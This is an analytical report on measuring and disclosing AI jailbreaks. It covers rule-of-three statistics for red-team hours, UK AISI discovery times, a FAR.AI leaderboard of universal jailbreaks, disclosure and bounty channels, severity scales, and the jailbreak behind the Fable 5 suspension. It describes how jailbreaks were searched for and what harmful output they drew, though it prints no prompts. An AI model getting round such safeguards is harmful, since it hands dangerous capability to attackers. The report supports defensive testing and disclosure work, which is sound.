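Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. The rule also works for time if the chance of success is the same in every hour. After *T* hours without a success, the 95% upper limit is about 3/*T* successes an hour.

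| Hours without a success | Highest rate not ruled out | Successes in 10,000 hours at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | One per 33 hours | 300 |
| 1,000 | One per 333 hours | 30 |
| 3,000 | One per 1,000 hours | 10 |
| 30,000 | One per 10,000 hours | 1 |

These are limits, not estimates, and the true rate after a clean test could be zero. But testing builds confidence slowly. To rule out a rate above one success per 10,000 hours, an organiser would need 30,000 hours of testing without a success.

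In the weeks before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, the company's own teams, the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations tested the model's safeguards for "thousands of hours in total", according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. None of them had found a universal jailbreak by the time of the statement.

Anthropic doesn't give an exact total. If 1,000 of the hours went into looking for a universal jailbreak, the true rate could be as high as one for every 333 hours of equally skilled work, or 30 in 10,000 hours. If 3,000 did, it could be as high as ten in 10,000 hours. 10,000 hours is a small amount for a model that Anthropic describes as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A hundred people working full time would reach that total in two and a half weeks.

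The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's two exercises of 2024 and 2025. Participants in the private bounty found no universal jailbreak in about 3,000 hours, and those in the public demonstration found one in about 3,700. If the true rate had been one per 3,700 hours in both, there would have been a 44% chance of finding none in the bounty. So luck alone could explain the difference, even without the changes Anthropic made between the two.

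### Why hours are not interchangeable

The rule of three treats every hour of testing as equivalent, which is often wrong. Suppose experts need at least seven hours to break a system. If 1,000 people each spend an hour on it, the organiser can report 1,000 hours without a success, even though nobody has worked long enough to succeed. Progress can also come suddenly, as it did for the first ring-building adversary against KataGo.

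When testers differ a lot in ability, counting people is safer than counting hours. For the 183 active participants in Anthropic's private bounty, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/183, or 1.6%. As many as one in 61 similar people might therefore have succeeded in the time these participants spent, which averaged about 16 hours. This is weak evidence about people who are more skilled or who keep trying for months.

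Real attackers can also share what they learn, while participants competing for a prize have reason not to. After somebody publishes a jailbreak, the next person may need only minutes to apply it. Even if people very rarely discover new jailbreaks, the system could still be easy to break for anyone who reads the forum where one was posted.

If a vendor repairs the system during a test, testers spent the earlier hours on a different version, and it isn't obvious that those hours should count towards confidence in the new one. They probably should if the repair only added a filter, because an attack that failed before is then unlikely to start working. Perhaps they shouldn't if the vendor also retrained the model or made the safeguards less restrictive.

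The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested. Anthropic thinks people will likely find universal jailbreaks for models like Fable 5 eventually. So when a test finds no universal jailbreak, that is better evidence that finding one will take a long time than that none exists.

### Timing the successes

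When some testers succeed and others don't, averaging only the successful times is misleading. Suppose five people test a system. One succeeds after 3 hours and another after 7, while the others give up after 5, 10 and 12 hours. The two successes took 5 hours on average, but that average leaves out the 27 hours the other three testers spent. Dividing all 37 hours by the two successes gives 18.5 hours per success, which is a reasonable estimate if the chance of success per hour is constant.

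If the chance changes over time, the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to study survival, is more suitable. It goes through the successes in order:

1. At 3 hours, one of the five testers succeeds, so 80% have not yet succeeded.
2. At 5 hours, one tester gives up and leaves the calculation.
3. At 7 hours, one of the three remaining testers succeeds. The share without a success falls to two-thirds of 80%, or 53%.

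The method therefore estimates that 47% of such testers would succeed within 7 hours if nobody gave up, compared with 40% from simply counting two successes among five people. It assumes that the people who gave up would have been as likely to succeed as those who continued. This assumption is explicit, but it is doubtful if people stop because they have run out of ideas.

Public reports rarely give a time for every tester. UK AISI reports how long its experts took to find a universal jailbreak for pairs of unnamed systems. The table gives the times from its December 2025 report.

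| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Two recent models from different providers, biological misuse | 30 minutes | Over ten times as long |
| One model, two kinds of request | 10 minutes (not biological) | 5 hours (biological) |
| Open-weight model and well-defended closed model | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

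The institute's often-repeated claim of a 40-fold increase in expert effort comes from the first row. For the earlier model, the tester only had to find and exploit a publicly known weakness, which worked on 98% of requests. The later model required a new and complex attack, which worked on 89%.

A single measurement from each of two systems would be weak evidence of which is harder to break. If the chance of success is constant over time, the discovery times of two equally hard systems will differ by a factor of three or more in half of all comparisons, so finding a failure in one model after two hours and in another after six is almost no evidence that the second is harder to break. A factor of 42 is much less likely to be luck. If the two systems are equally hard, the chance that the second takes at least 42 times as long as the first is 1 in 43, or about 2%.

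Even this overstates the evidence if the institute chose the pair because the contrast was striking. The difference is convincing because an attack already in circulation worked on the earlier model, while the later one required a new attack. But the comparison covers only one pair of models and one kind of misuse, and other comparisons could make progress look much faster or slower.

The third row of the table is probably the most useful for someone judging a product. The same model took 10 minutes or 5 hours to break, depending on what the tester asked for. Vendors concentrate their defences on biological misuse, and some classifiers detect only particular kinds of request, so a discovery time is almost meaningless unless it is reported with the type of request.

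More capable models were not much more resistant to attack either. The AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from the 2025 agent competition, and found that the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mainly to how much work the developer puts into them.

### A leaderboard measured in jailbreaks and dollars

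FAR.AI tried to replace measurements of how long individual experts took to find failures with a procedure it could run the same way on every model. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of four flagship models in June and July 2026. The team includes Kellin Pelrine, who had earlier learned to beat KataGo by hand.

The researchers assembled 1,500 candidate jailbreaks, mostly from publicly known techniques. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. The requests covered five kinds of harm: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

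The researchers first tried each candidate jailbreak on eight requests for each kind of harm, because running every candidate on all 360 requests would have been too expensive. Candidates that succeeded on at least half of the requests for one kind were tried on 24 new requests of that kind. Those that again succeeded on at least half were tested on all 72 requests of that kind. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of those 72, even if it failed on other kinds of harm.

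| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random candidates | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert candidates | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The gap between the top two rows and the bottom two is far too large to be chance. The counts overstate the number of separate weaknesses, because many candidates share the same parts. The average costs don't correct for this overlap, because they are total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. A separate estimate of the cost to an attacker who needs only one jailbreak does discount near-copies. Depending on the kind of harm, it ranges from $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and from $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These ranges exclude biology, where random search found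 no jailbreaks. Both measures apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating the price of an attack.

The leaderboard also shows unusually clearly how much expertise helps. Random search needed about 16 candidates to find each universal jailbreak against Grok 4.5, while the expert needed 1.3. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, random search needed 56 and the expert 2.2. The expert's judgement therefore made each attempt 12 times as productive against Grok and 26 times as productive against Gemini, even though the expert didn't tailor the candidates to either model. When unskilled testers find no failures, a skilled tester could still find one within a few attempts.

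The rule of three also applies to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Testing 1,000 random candidates found no universal jailbreak, which puts the upper limit on their share of the possible combinations at 0.3%. There are more than 100 million combinations, so 300,000 of them could still be universal jailbreaks, many of them near-copies of one another. Random search would need at least 333 candidates on average to find one, but an expert might need far fewer.

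Timm and colleagues use the same rule to set a minimum cost where they found nothing. They are 95% confident that an attacker using their procedure would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak for a given kind of harm, if one exists. The figure is the same for every clean result, so it can't be used to tell whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is more robust. The same minimum applies to biological requests to Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where random search found nothing. This fits UK AISI's finding that biology is usually the best-defended area.

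The cost of discovery also depends on how the attacker works. For Grok 4.5, the median corrected estimate across the five kinds of harm is $164 if the attacker first tries each candidate on eight requests, and $925 if the attacker goes straight to the full test. The models ranked in the same order in every variation the researchers tried.

The automated grader probably missed some successes. When FAR.AI's staff checked 600 answers, they found it had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers. If it missed successes at that rate for every jailbreak, one that worked on 85% of requests would score only about 65% and fail to qualify. A jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. The researchers couldn't measure this miss rate for Claude or GPT models because the sample contained no successful jailbreaks of either.

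The leaderboard's most important limitation is that it tests only attacks prepared in advance. It leaves out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which Timm and colleagues expect to be most useful against the strongest safeguards. They therefore say that a secure model should pass the test, but that passing doesn't guarantee security.

### Comparing results under different access

FAR.AI found no failures in GPT-5.6 Sol in July, while UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain in every round of its testing, often within hours. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the tests differed. UK AISI's testers had inside information about the safeguards and could adapt to each response, whereas FAR.AI fixed its candidate attacks in advance and ran them through the ordinary API. FAR.AI also tested the model after its release, when OpenAI had already worked to reproduce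 and mitigate the specific jailbreaks UK AISI had reported.

Neither result is a good estimate of how long an outsider would take. UK AISI's figure in hours is probably too low, because outsiders don't see the classifiers at work. FAR.AI's result may make the model look too secure, because an outsider can adapt. It would be a mistake to divide one result by the other or to put both on the same scale.

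The contrast is even larger for Claude Fable 5, and it comes from how success is defined. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) describes an automated campaign that used 7,826 different harmful requests. It produced 620 harmful answers from Fable 5, 1,315 from Opus 4.8 and 1,282 from Fable 5.1. An answer counted only if at least four of five judge models from different vendors confirmed it. Fable 5 could give those 620 answers even if no universal jailbreak existed, because each was a single failure and need not have come from a method that worked widely. The count of harmful answers is more useful to someone worried about one particular dangerous answer, and the count of universal jailbreaks is more useful to someone worried about sustained misuse.

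Researchers count hours in different ways. UK AISI reports the time an expert spent before succeeding, while the figure of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours in Anthropic's demonstration includes the time of participants who failed. A team of ten working for a day might report one day or 80 hours. An automated search may run thousands of attempts in an hour, and reports often leave out the time spent building it.

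An organiser could measure how much access matters by giving inside information to a random half of the testers. If the chance of success stays constant over time, a handful of successes in each group should be enough to detect a tenfold difference in discovery time. Detecting a twofold difference 80% of the time would take about 33 successes in each group, which few safeguard tests could reach.

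Published tests of the newest models may not measure safeguards at all. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 1, 2026) covers attacks on a simulated company network with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. It measures what the models can do once someone is past the safeguards, so it doesn't report how long a jailbreak took to find. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted when the two GPT-6.2 models refuse high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". Discovery times for GPT-5.6 may therefore be a poor guide to its successors, which are not necessarily harder to jailbreak.

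Testers also need access to a model before they can measure how soon they find failures. In a letter published in September 2026, UK AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. In October, Britain's AI minister confirmed that the institute was testing other recent models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A model may have no published discovery time because independent testers never had access to it.

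## Reporting a failure to the vendor

OpenAI was waiting for the results when UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Outsiders who find a jailbreak must first work out who accepts such reports, what they would have to sign, and whether they may tell anyone else. The vendor can't start on a fix until it learns of the failure.

### Coordinated disclosure in ordinary software

For ordinary software, security researchers and vendors have mostly settled these questions through a practice called coordinated disclosure. It usually works like this:

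1. The researcher reports the flaw privately to the vendor, with enough detail to reproduce it.
2. Both sides observe an embargo, typically of a few months, during which the researcher publishes nothing but can still warn other affected parties in private.
3. The vendor writes a fix and gets it to users.
4. The researcher publishes the finding and takes the credit.

An embargo on publication keeps attackers from reading about a flaw while it is unfixed, and its end date gives the vendor a reason to fix the flaw quickly.

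When a flaw affects many vendors, researchers can report it to CERT/CC, a coordination centre that has operated at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute since 1988. It works with all the affected vendors on fixes, arranges the embargo and publishes an advisory after the fixes are out, so no single vendor can suppress the finding.

Anthropic follows similar rules when it finds flaws in other people's software. It aims to publish the details after 30 days for the more serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or after a patch is released. Testers in its own application-only jailbreak bounty have no such deadline, since they need the company's consent to publish even after a fix.

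The process for reporting software flaws doesn't fit jailbreaks perfectly. A software flaw is usually in one product's code and a patch removes it, whereas a jailbreak may work on several companies' models, and a filter that stops one wording may miss another. The report can also be dangerous, because convincing evidence of a jailbreak for chemical weapons includes some of the harmful information the model gave.

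### Where a jailbreak report can go

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that most outsiders have no safe way to report a dangerous jailbreak. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, an AI safety non-profit, and has found universal jailbreaks in several model families. Adam Gleave worked on the attacks on KataGo and now runs FAR.AI. The table combines their survey, published in August, with terms from OpenAI's and Anthropic's pages.

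| Vendor and channel | What it accepts | Confidentiality | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, bio bounty | Universal jailbreaks for biology, from accepted applicants | Non-disclosure agreement covering everything | $25,000 for the first full success (GPT-5.5 round) |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Abuse and safety risks, from anyone; most jailbreaks excluded | – | Case by case for unlisted flaws |
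| Anthropic, classifier bounty | Jailbreaks of its constitutional classifiers, from accepted applicants | No disclosure without consent, even after a fix | Sliding scale |
| Anthropic, cyber programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, from anyone | No agreement to sign; timing of publication coordinated with Anthropic | None |
| Google | Jailbreaks excluded from its vulnerability programme; feedback forms in the product | – | None |
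| Meta | Jailbreaks excluded from its vulnerability programme | – | None |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Jailbreaks excluded from its bounty; an email address for safety reports | – | None |

OpenAI's two bounties don't cover every jailbreak. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (OpenAI, 2026) states that the non-disclosure agreement (NDA) covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. OpenAI later moved the programme to GPT-5.6 and kept the NDA and the application process. On March 25, OpenAI opened the public Safety Bug Bounty for risks that don't count as security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* reports that jailbreaks in general are out of scope for the public bounty. OpenAI handles particular kinds of harm through private campaigns.

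The exclusion makes sense for the examples OpenAI gives, which Infosecurity Magazine lists as jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information anyone could look up. OpenAI will also consider flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a clear fix. It might therefore consider a serious jailbreak, but people would have to submit one to find out.

Anthropic's two programmes differ more from each other than from any competitor's. Anthropic sets rewards for its classifier bounty at its sole discretion, using an internal rubric. Anyone can report to the cyber programme without signing anything. Barton-Cooper and Gleave doubt that the difference reflects the severity of the risks, since the classifier bounty has the stricter terms and covers chemical and biological weapons. They attribute it to outside pressure, because Anthropic set up the cyber programme after the US government suspended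 access to Fable 5 over a reported cyber jailbreak.

Google users can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or fill in a form explaining why the content is illegal in their country. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried both and found that the feedback button gives no acknowledgement and no way to track the report. Both routes are for reporting a particular answer, and neither has a place to describe a method, such as a universal jailbreak, that produces many such answers.

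People outside the bounty programs can sometimes report failures another way. When Anthropic expanded its bounty in 2024, it also gave an email address where anyone could report a safety problem with enough detail to replicate it. How much such an address helps depends on who reads the messages. Gleave has contacts at most of the large developers, but he and Barton-Cooper say they have had to approach staff personally to get findings to the right team.

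### Telling other vendors, and staying out of trouble

Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on three companies' models would ideally tell all three on the same day. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it unclear whether the terms of the two bounties that require an NDA allow this, and that uncertainty is enough to stop a careful person from writing to a second company.

Anthropic's other policies are more open to reporting flaws to other AI companies, though not entirely consistent. For flaws in its computer systems, Anthropic asks finders to send separate reports to every AI organisation affected. In the terms of its public bounty, Anthropic says that researchers are free to report similar vulnerabilities elsewhere, but also asks them not to tell any third party that a flaw exists until it has confirmed in writing that they may. Third parties presumably include other AI companies, so a tester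 would do well to ask for that confirmation in the first message.

Vendors can pass findings to one another even where testers can't. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose *Publications* page dates its information-sharing agreement to March 2025 and a progress update to February 2026. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use the agreement. Without such figures, a tester who has told one company can't assume that the others know.

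Researchers who test models may also lack legal protection. Many security programmes offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take action against researchers who follow the rules. Trying to get harmful answers out of a model usually breaks the vendor's usage policy, and a safe harbour written for security flaws may not apply if the vendor has excluded jailbreaks from the programme. HackerOne, which hosts Anthropic's public programmes, records general safe harbour and AI safe harbour separately. Its record for an older Anthropic programme, now closed, lists general safe harbour but leaves the AI field empty. The empty field doesn't prove that testers lacked protection, but they would have had to ask whether they were covered.

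### Reports to xAI and Moonshot

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to the safety address at xAI (since renamed SpaceXAI). He attached screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon capable of mass destruction. He received only an automatic reply.

The automatic reply shows that the message arrived, but not that a person read it. He had used the address xAI gives for such problems, and nearly a year later he did not know whether anyone had acted. xAI may have fixed the weakness without telling him, and this is one report, described by the person who sent it. The following summer, FAR.AI easily found universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5. That is a different model, so the result is weak evidence about what happened to his report, but it makes it harder to believe that xAI had the problem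 under control.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain such silence. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could later help someone prove negligence. As evidence that AI companies worry about liability, Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite OpenAI's testimony in April 2026 in favour of a bill to limit liability for mass harm from frontier AI, a position OpenAI later softened. The testimony shows that OpenAI cares about liability, but not that SpaceXAI ignored an email because of it. SpaceXAI may simply have had too few people answering email. Fear of lawsuits could also be a reason to reply, since a company that ignored a detailed warning might look worse in court than one that answered.

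In July 2026, the British security company Mindgard found that it could jailbreak two of the Chinese company Moonshot AI's models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, into giving instructions related to biological weapons and contract killings. The weakness in K2.6 might also have allowed someone to run code on computing resources and open an internet connection. According to Aliyeva, in *AI can create bioweapons and plan assassinations*, Mindgard emailed Moonshot on July 27 and wrote again about a week later. Moonshot then began an internal security review.

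The second email suggests that the first got no satisfactory answer, although a week is not long for a company to assess such a report. Aliyeva mentions no fix. She also does not say when the review began, so we cannot tell from her account whether Mindgard's private notices were enough to start it or whether publicity helped.

### How much should stay secret

Testers who object to the NDAs can keep their findings to themselves or, as many do, post them on X. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this is the predictable result of agreements that protect companies' reputations more than the public. Some capable people may not take part at all. When OpenAI announced the GPT-5.5 bounty, most commenters on the forum Hacker News were critical, and one who works in the field wrote that signing an NDA was "a lot to ask". Nobody has counted the researchers who stayed away, and these commenters are not a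 representative sample.

Anthropic's cyber programme is the most open of those in the table but pays nothing, even though the company has warned that a malicious person who finds a jailbreak may sell it on the black market if there are no legitimate, well-paid channels for reporting it.

Vendors have a good argument for keeping a jailbreak secret until they fix it. An attacker can often use a published jailbreak by copying text, without writing software. Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that publishing a powerful jailbreak is unsafe, because people could use it to get dangerous information before the vendor responds.

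There is also a case for keeping some details secret after a fix, which their essay discusses only briefly. If a fix stops one version of an attack but not similar ones, publishing the old version can help attackers develop the next one. Something like this happened in Go, where new attacks on the repaired KataGo built on older ones. An embargo of a few months works well for software because a patch usually closes the hole for anyone who installs it. It is much less clear when it becomes safe to publish a jailbreak.

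But this argument justifies less secrecy than the companies impose. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let NDAs cover full prompts and harmful answers. They want testers to be free to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay, and to tell governments and other affected vendors. Saying "I found a universal jailbreak in this model in May, and the company fixed it in July" gives an attacker very little help, and it would give everyone else two of the dates they need to judge how fast the company responds.

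Google objects to any disclosure programme for jailbreaks because, it says, fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Each side may be right about a different kind of repair, since blocking a reported attack is much easier than removing the underlying weakness. Even if Google is right that the real solution takes years, that doesn't justify having no way to receive a detailed report, because a slow repair makes it more important to know early which weaknesses people have found.

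Gleave and Barton-Cooper both find jailbreaks and would gain from better-paid and more open programmes. FAR.AI also tests models for OpenAI and other developers, so Gleave has some reason not to annoy them. He complains that companies listen but dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetable and don't promise to act.

### Grading how serious a jailbreak is

Disputes about severity are hard to resolve when each vendor uses a private rubric. A company that likes to announce that its model withstood outside testing also has a motive to grade a successful attack as minor. In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a common scale for cyber jailbreaks, on which it had worked with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has four axes:

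- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or tasks the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack.
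- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score.

The grader adds the four scores to get a provisional level: none (CJS-0), low, medium, high or critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak exposed a new critical flaw in widely used software, if no fix was likely soon, or if the jailbreak became more dangerous when combined with other open findings. If the capability gain is zero, however, scoring stops immediately and the result is CJS-0.

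Anthropic illustrates that rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large, and so the level would have been high. If a jailbroken model finds it today, the level is zero, because every scanner already detects it.

This makes sense for deciding what to fix first. But a jailbreak's grade can fall to zero without any repair, because other tools or less guarded models have caught up. A low grade means only that an attacker gains little from the jailbreak, so anyone assessing whether the safeguard is robust should count a CJS-0 jailbreak as a failure like any other.

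The capability axis also fits an argument Anthropic had just made in its own defence. In its account of the jailbreak behind Fable 5's suspension, Anthropic emphasised that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. The argument may well be correct, and a sensible scale would have to consider it, but Anthropic's stake in the result is a reason to have people outside the company do the comparison.

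A jailbreak scores zero for discoverability if finding it took months of specialist work, or if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. A trusted reporter who keeps a finding confidential can therefore lower its severity, and with it the pressure on the vendor to act. The rule is reasonable if nobody else is likely to find the same technique, but GPT-Red seems to have rediscovered a known kind of attack, so one person's silence offers limited protection.

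### What the Frontier Model Forum changed

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a similar framework, also for cyber jailbreaks. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum is taking comments until December 21. The Forum advises against relying on the scores until then. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls Anthropic's draft "strikingly similar" but reports no confirmation that Anthropic helped write the new framework.

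| | Anthropic's draft, July 2026 | Forum's version 1.0, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Factors | Capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization, discoverability | Capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment, ease of discovery |
| Grouping | What the attacker gains; how soon it becomes a real problem | Severity; likelihood |
| Highest capability gain | Expert-level output with severe consequences | Roughly what the model can do without safeguards |
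| Lowest ease of discovery | Months of specialist work, or a confidential report | Very high cost, privileged access or special infrastructure |
| Baseline | Tools available at the time | Tools available at the time |

The Forum scores each factor from zero to three. It treats capability gain as the most important factor and uses it to limit how far the other scores can raise or lower the result. For scope, a jailbreak gets a three if it works without redesign in at least two unrelated areas, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. For ease of deployment, it gets a zero if a knowledgeable person has to steer the model throughout, and a three if a novice can start an automated attack with little effort.

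The new definition of the highest capability gain is easier to test, because it requires comparing two versions of one model rather than making a judgement about experts. OpenAI had already made such a comparison with its best machine-found jailbreak of GPT-5.6. But outsiders can rarely use a model with its safeguards off, so the vendor may be the only one who can give the top score.

Tom's Hardware doesn't mention confidentiality in its description of the discovery score. If the Forum has dropped that condition, a finding no longer looks less serious because the person who reported it kept it confidential. The description does mention privileged access, which matters for government testers. A jailbreak that UK AISI found through its privileged access to OpenAI's classifiers might score low on discovery even if it could do severe harm.

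The Forum also says that a zero is no reason to ignore a jailbreak. The vendor should handle it under its ordinary policies instead.

Neither scale counts how many companies' models a jailbreak works on, but 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a framework that rates a technique as more severe if it works on more models and more vendors' products. 0DIN runs its own bug bounty and says it uses the framework to sort hundreds of submissions a month. The number of vendors affected is probably more useful to a coordinator, who has to decide whom to warn, than to a company deciding what to repair in its own product.

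### FLARE-AI and a clearing house

In July 2026, researchers from six American universities, including MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's coordination process. This lets testers report through an institution that software vendors already know. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the project as early-stage, and it depends on AI companies choosing to respond. A company that excludes jailbreaks from its own programme may still decline to act on a report that CERT/CC forwards.

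Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearing house dedicated to AI models. It would work roughly as follows:

1. It checks who the submitters are and accepts their reports all year round.
2. It grades each report on one public rubric, with help from outside specialists.
3. It notifies all affected companies and relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a reasonable repair.
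4. After the embargo, it helps the submitter publish and pays a bounty from money that the companies contribute.
5. It publishes statistics for each model on how often people find jailbreaks, how severe they are and how long the fixes take.

The submitter would report once instead of negotiating with five companies, and the clearing house would have an independent record of when each company learned of the problem.

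The proposed clearing house would hold working jailbreaks against every major model, making it a very attractive target for thieves, so it would need strong security from the start. Companies that pay for it might try to influence the grading. Shared embargoes are awkward when companies work at different speeds. If one company fixes the problem in a week and another has done nothing after three months, publishing exposes the slow company's users, while waiting removes the pressure on that company to act. Publishing only a general description would reduce this conflict.

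Some of the benefits don't require a new institution. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers to publish their rubrics now, narrow their NDAs, keep their programmes open all year and share jailbreak data with one another. They also want submitters to be able to appeal to an independent expert, whom the company could overrule only with its leadership's approval. These steps would cost little compared with running a frontier model, and Anthropic's cyber programme already does some of this.

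Governments could also make some of this compulsory. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that a clearing house would give regulators a basis for mandatory deadlines. Rules such as the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB-53, a transparency law for frontier developers, already shape developers' safety documents. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, drew on both for an example safety framework, which companies can adapt but which has no legal force. A duty to report serious incidents to a government would not necessarily cover a tester's finding, because a jailbreak that nobody has yet misused may not count as an incident. A rule covering testers' findings would have to state whether a company must accept reports from strangers, how soon it must answer, and which other companies and authorities it must tell.

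## How long vendors take to fix what is reported

Public accounts of reported AI failures usually omit at least one of the dates needed to work out how long the company took to fix them. Some of the best-documented cases involve assistants whose makers already had a process for handling ordinary security flaws. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software, that could have leaked a user's data. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the details became public in June as CVE-2025-32711, an entry in the main public list of software vulnerabilities. Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers.

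In August 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a series of flaws in AI coding tools and other assistants. Microsoft fixed one in its coding assistant GitHub Copilot 44 days after he reported it. Cognition acknowledged a report about its coding agent Devin but, as far as Rehberger knew, had not fixed the problem more than 120 days later.

The table puts these cases next to others from the public record. A dash means that accounts of the case give no date.

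| Case | Release | Vendor told | Fix reached users | Fix confirmed | Report to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, ring attack | June 2022 | By December 15, 2022 | No lasting fix by May 2024 | Retests broke the repairs | At least 17 months |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, CVE-2025-32711 | November 2023 | January 2025 | May 2025 | – | About 4 months |
| Devin | – | April 2025 | – | – | Over 120 days |
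| GitHub Copilot, CVE-2025-53773 | – | By June 29, 2025 | August 12, 2025 | – | At least 44 days |
| xAI, universal jailbreak | – | October 2025 | – | – | Unknown |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 | June 9–12, 2026 | July 1, 2026 | CAISI test, by June 30 | 19–22 days |
| Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm | – | July 27, 2026 | – | – | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, image bug | September 22, 2026 | – | September 25, 2026 | – | Unknown |

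Only three of the eight rows have dates for both the report and a fix. Where the fix column is blank, the vendor may still have repaired the system without telling anyone. The 44 days for GitHub Copilot are a minimum because Microsoft told Rehberger it was already tracking the problem when he reported it.

Averaging the last column would give a misleading estimate of how long vendors usually take. These cases are public because a researcher, a journalist or the vendor chose to write about them, and researchers have more reason to write about a vendor that ignored their report than about one that quietly fixed the problem in a week.

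### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 is unusually well documented, mostly because the US government intervened. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards and limited Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work.

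Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic, they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The timeline below combines Anthropic's statements with two press accounts, Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). Times are Eastern.

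| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 9–11 | Amazon tells Anthropic about the jailbreak |
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells White House officials and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent |
| June 12, early | Officials spend hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to one of them |
| June 12, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
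| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives an export-control order |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | All users lose access |
| June 14 | Anthropic's senior technical staff are in Washington for talks |
| June 16 | The talks have ended without agreement |
| June 26 | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns |

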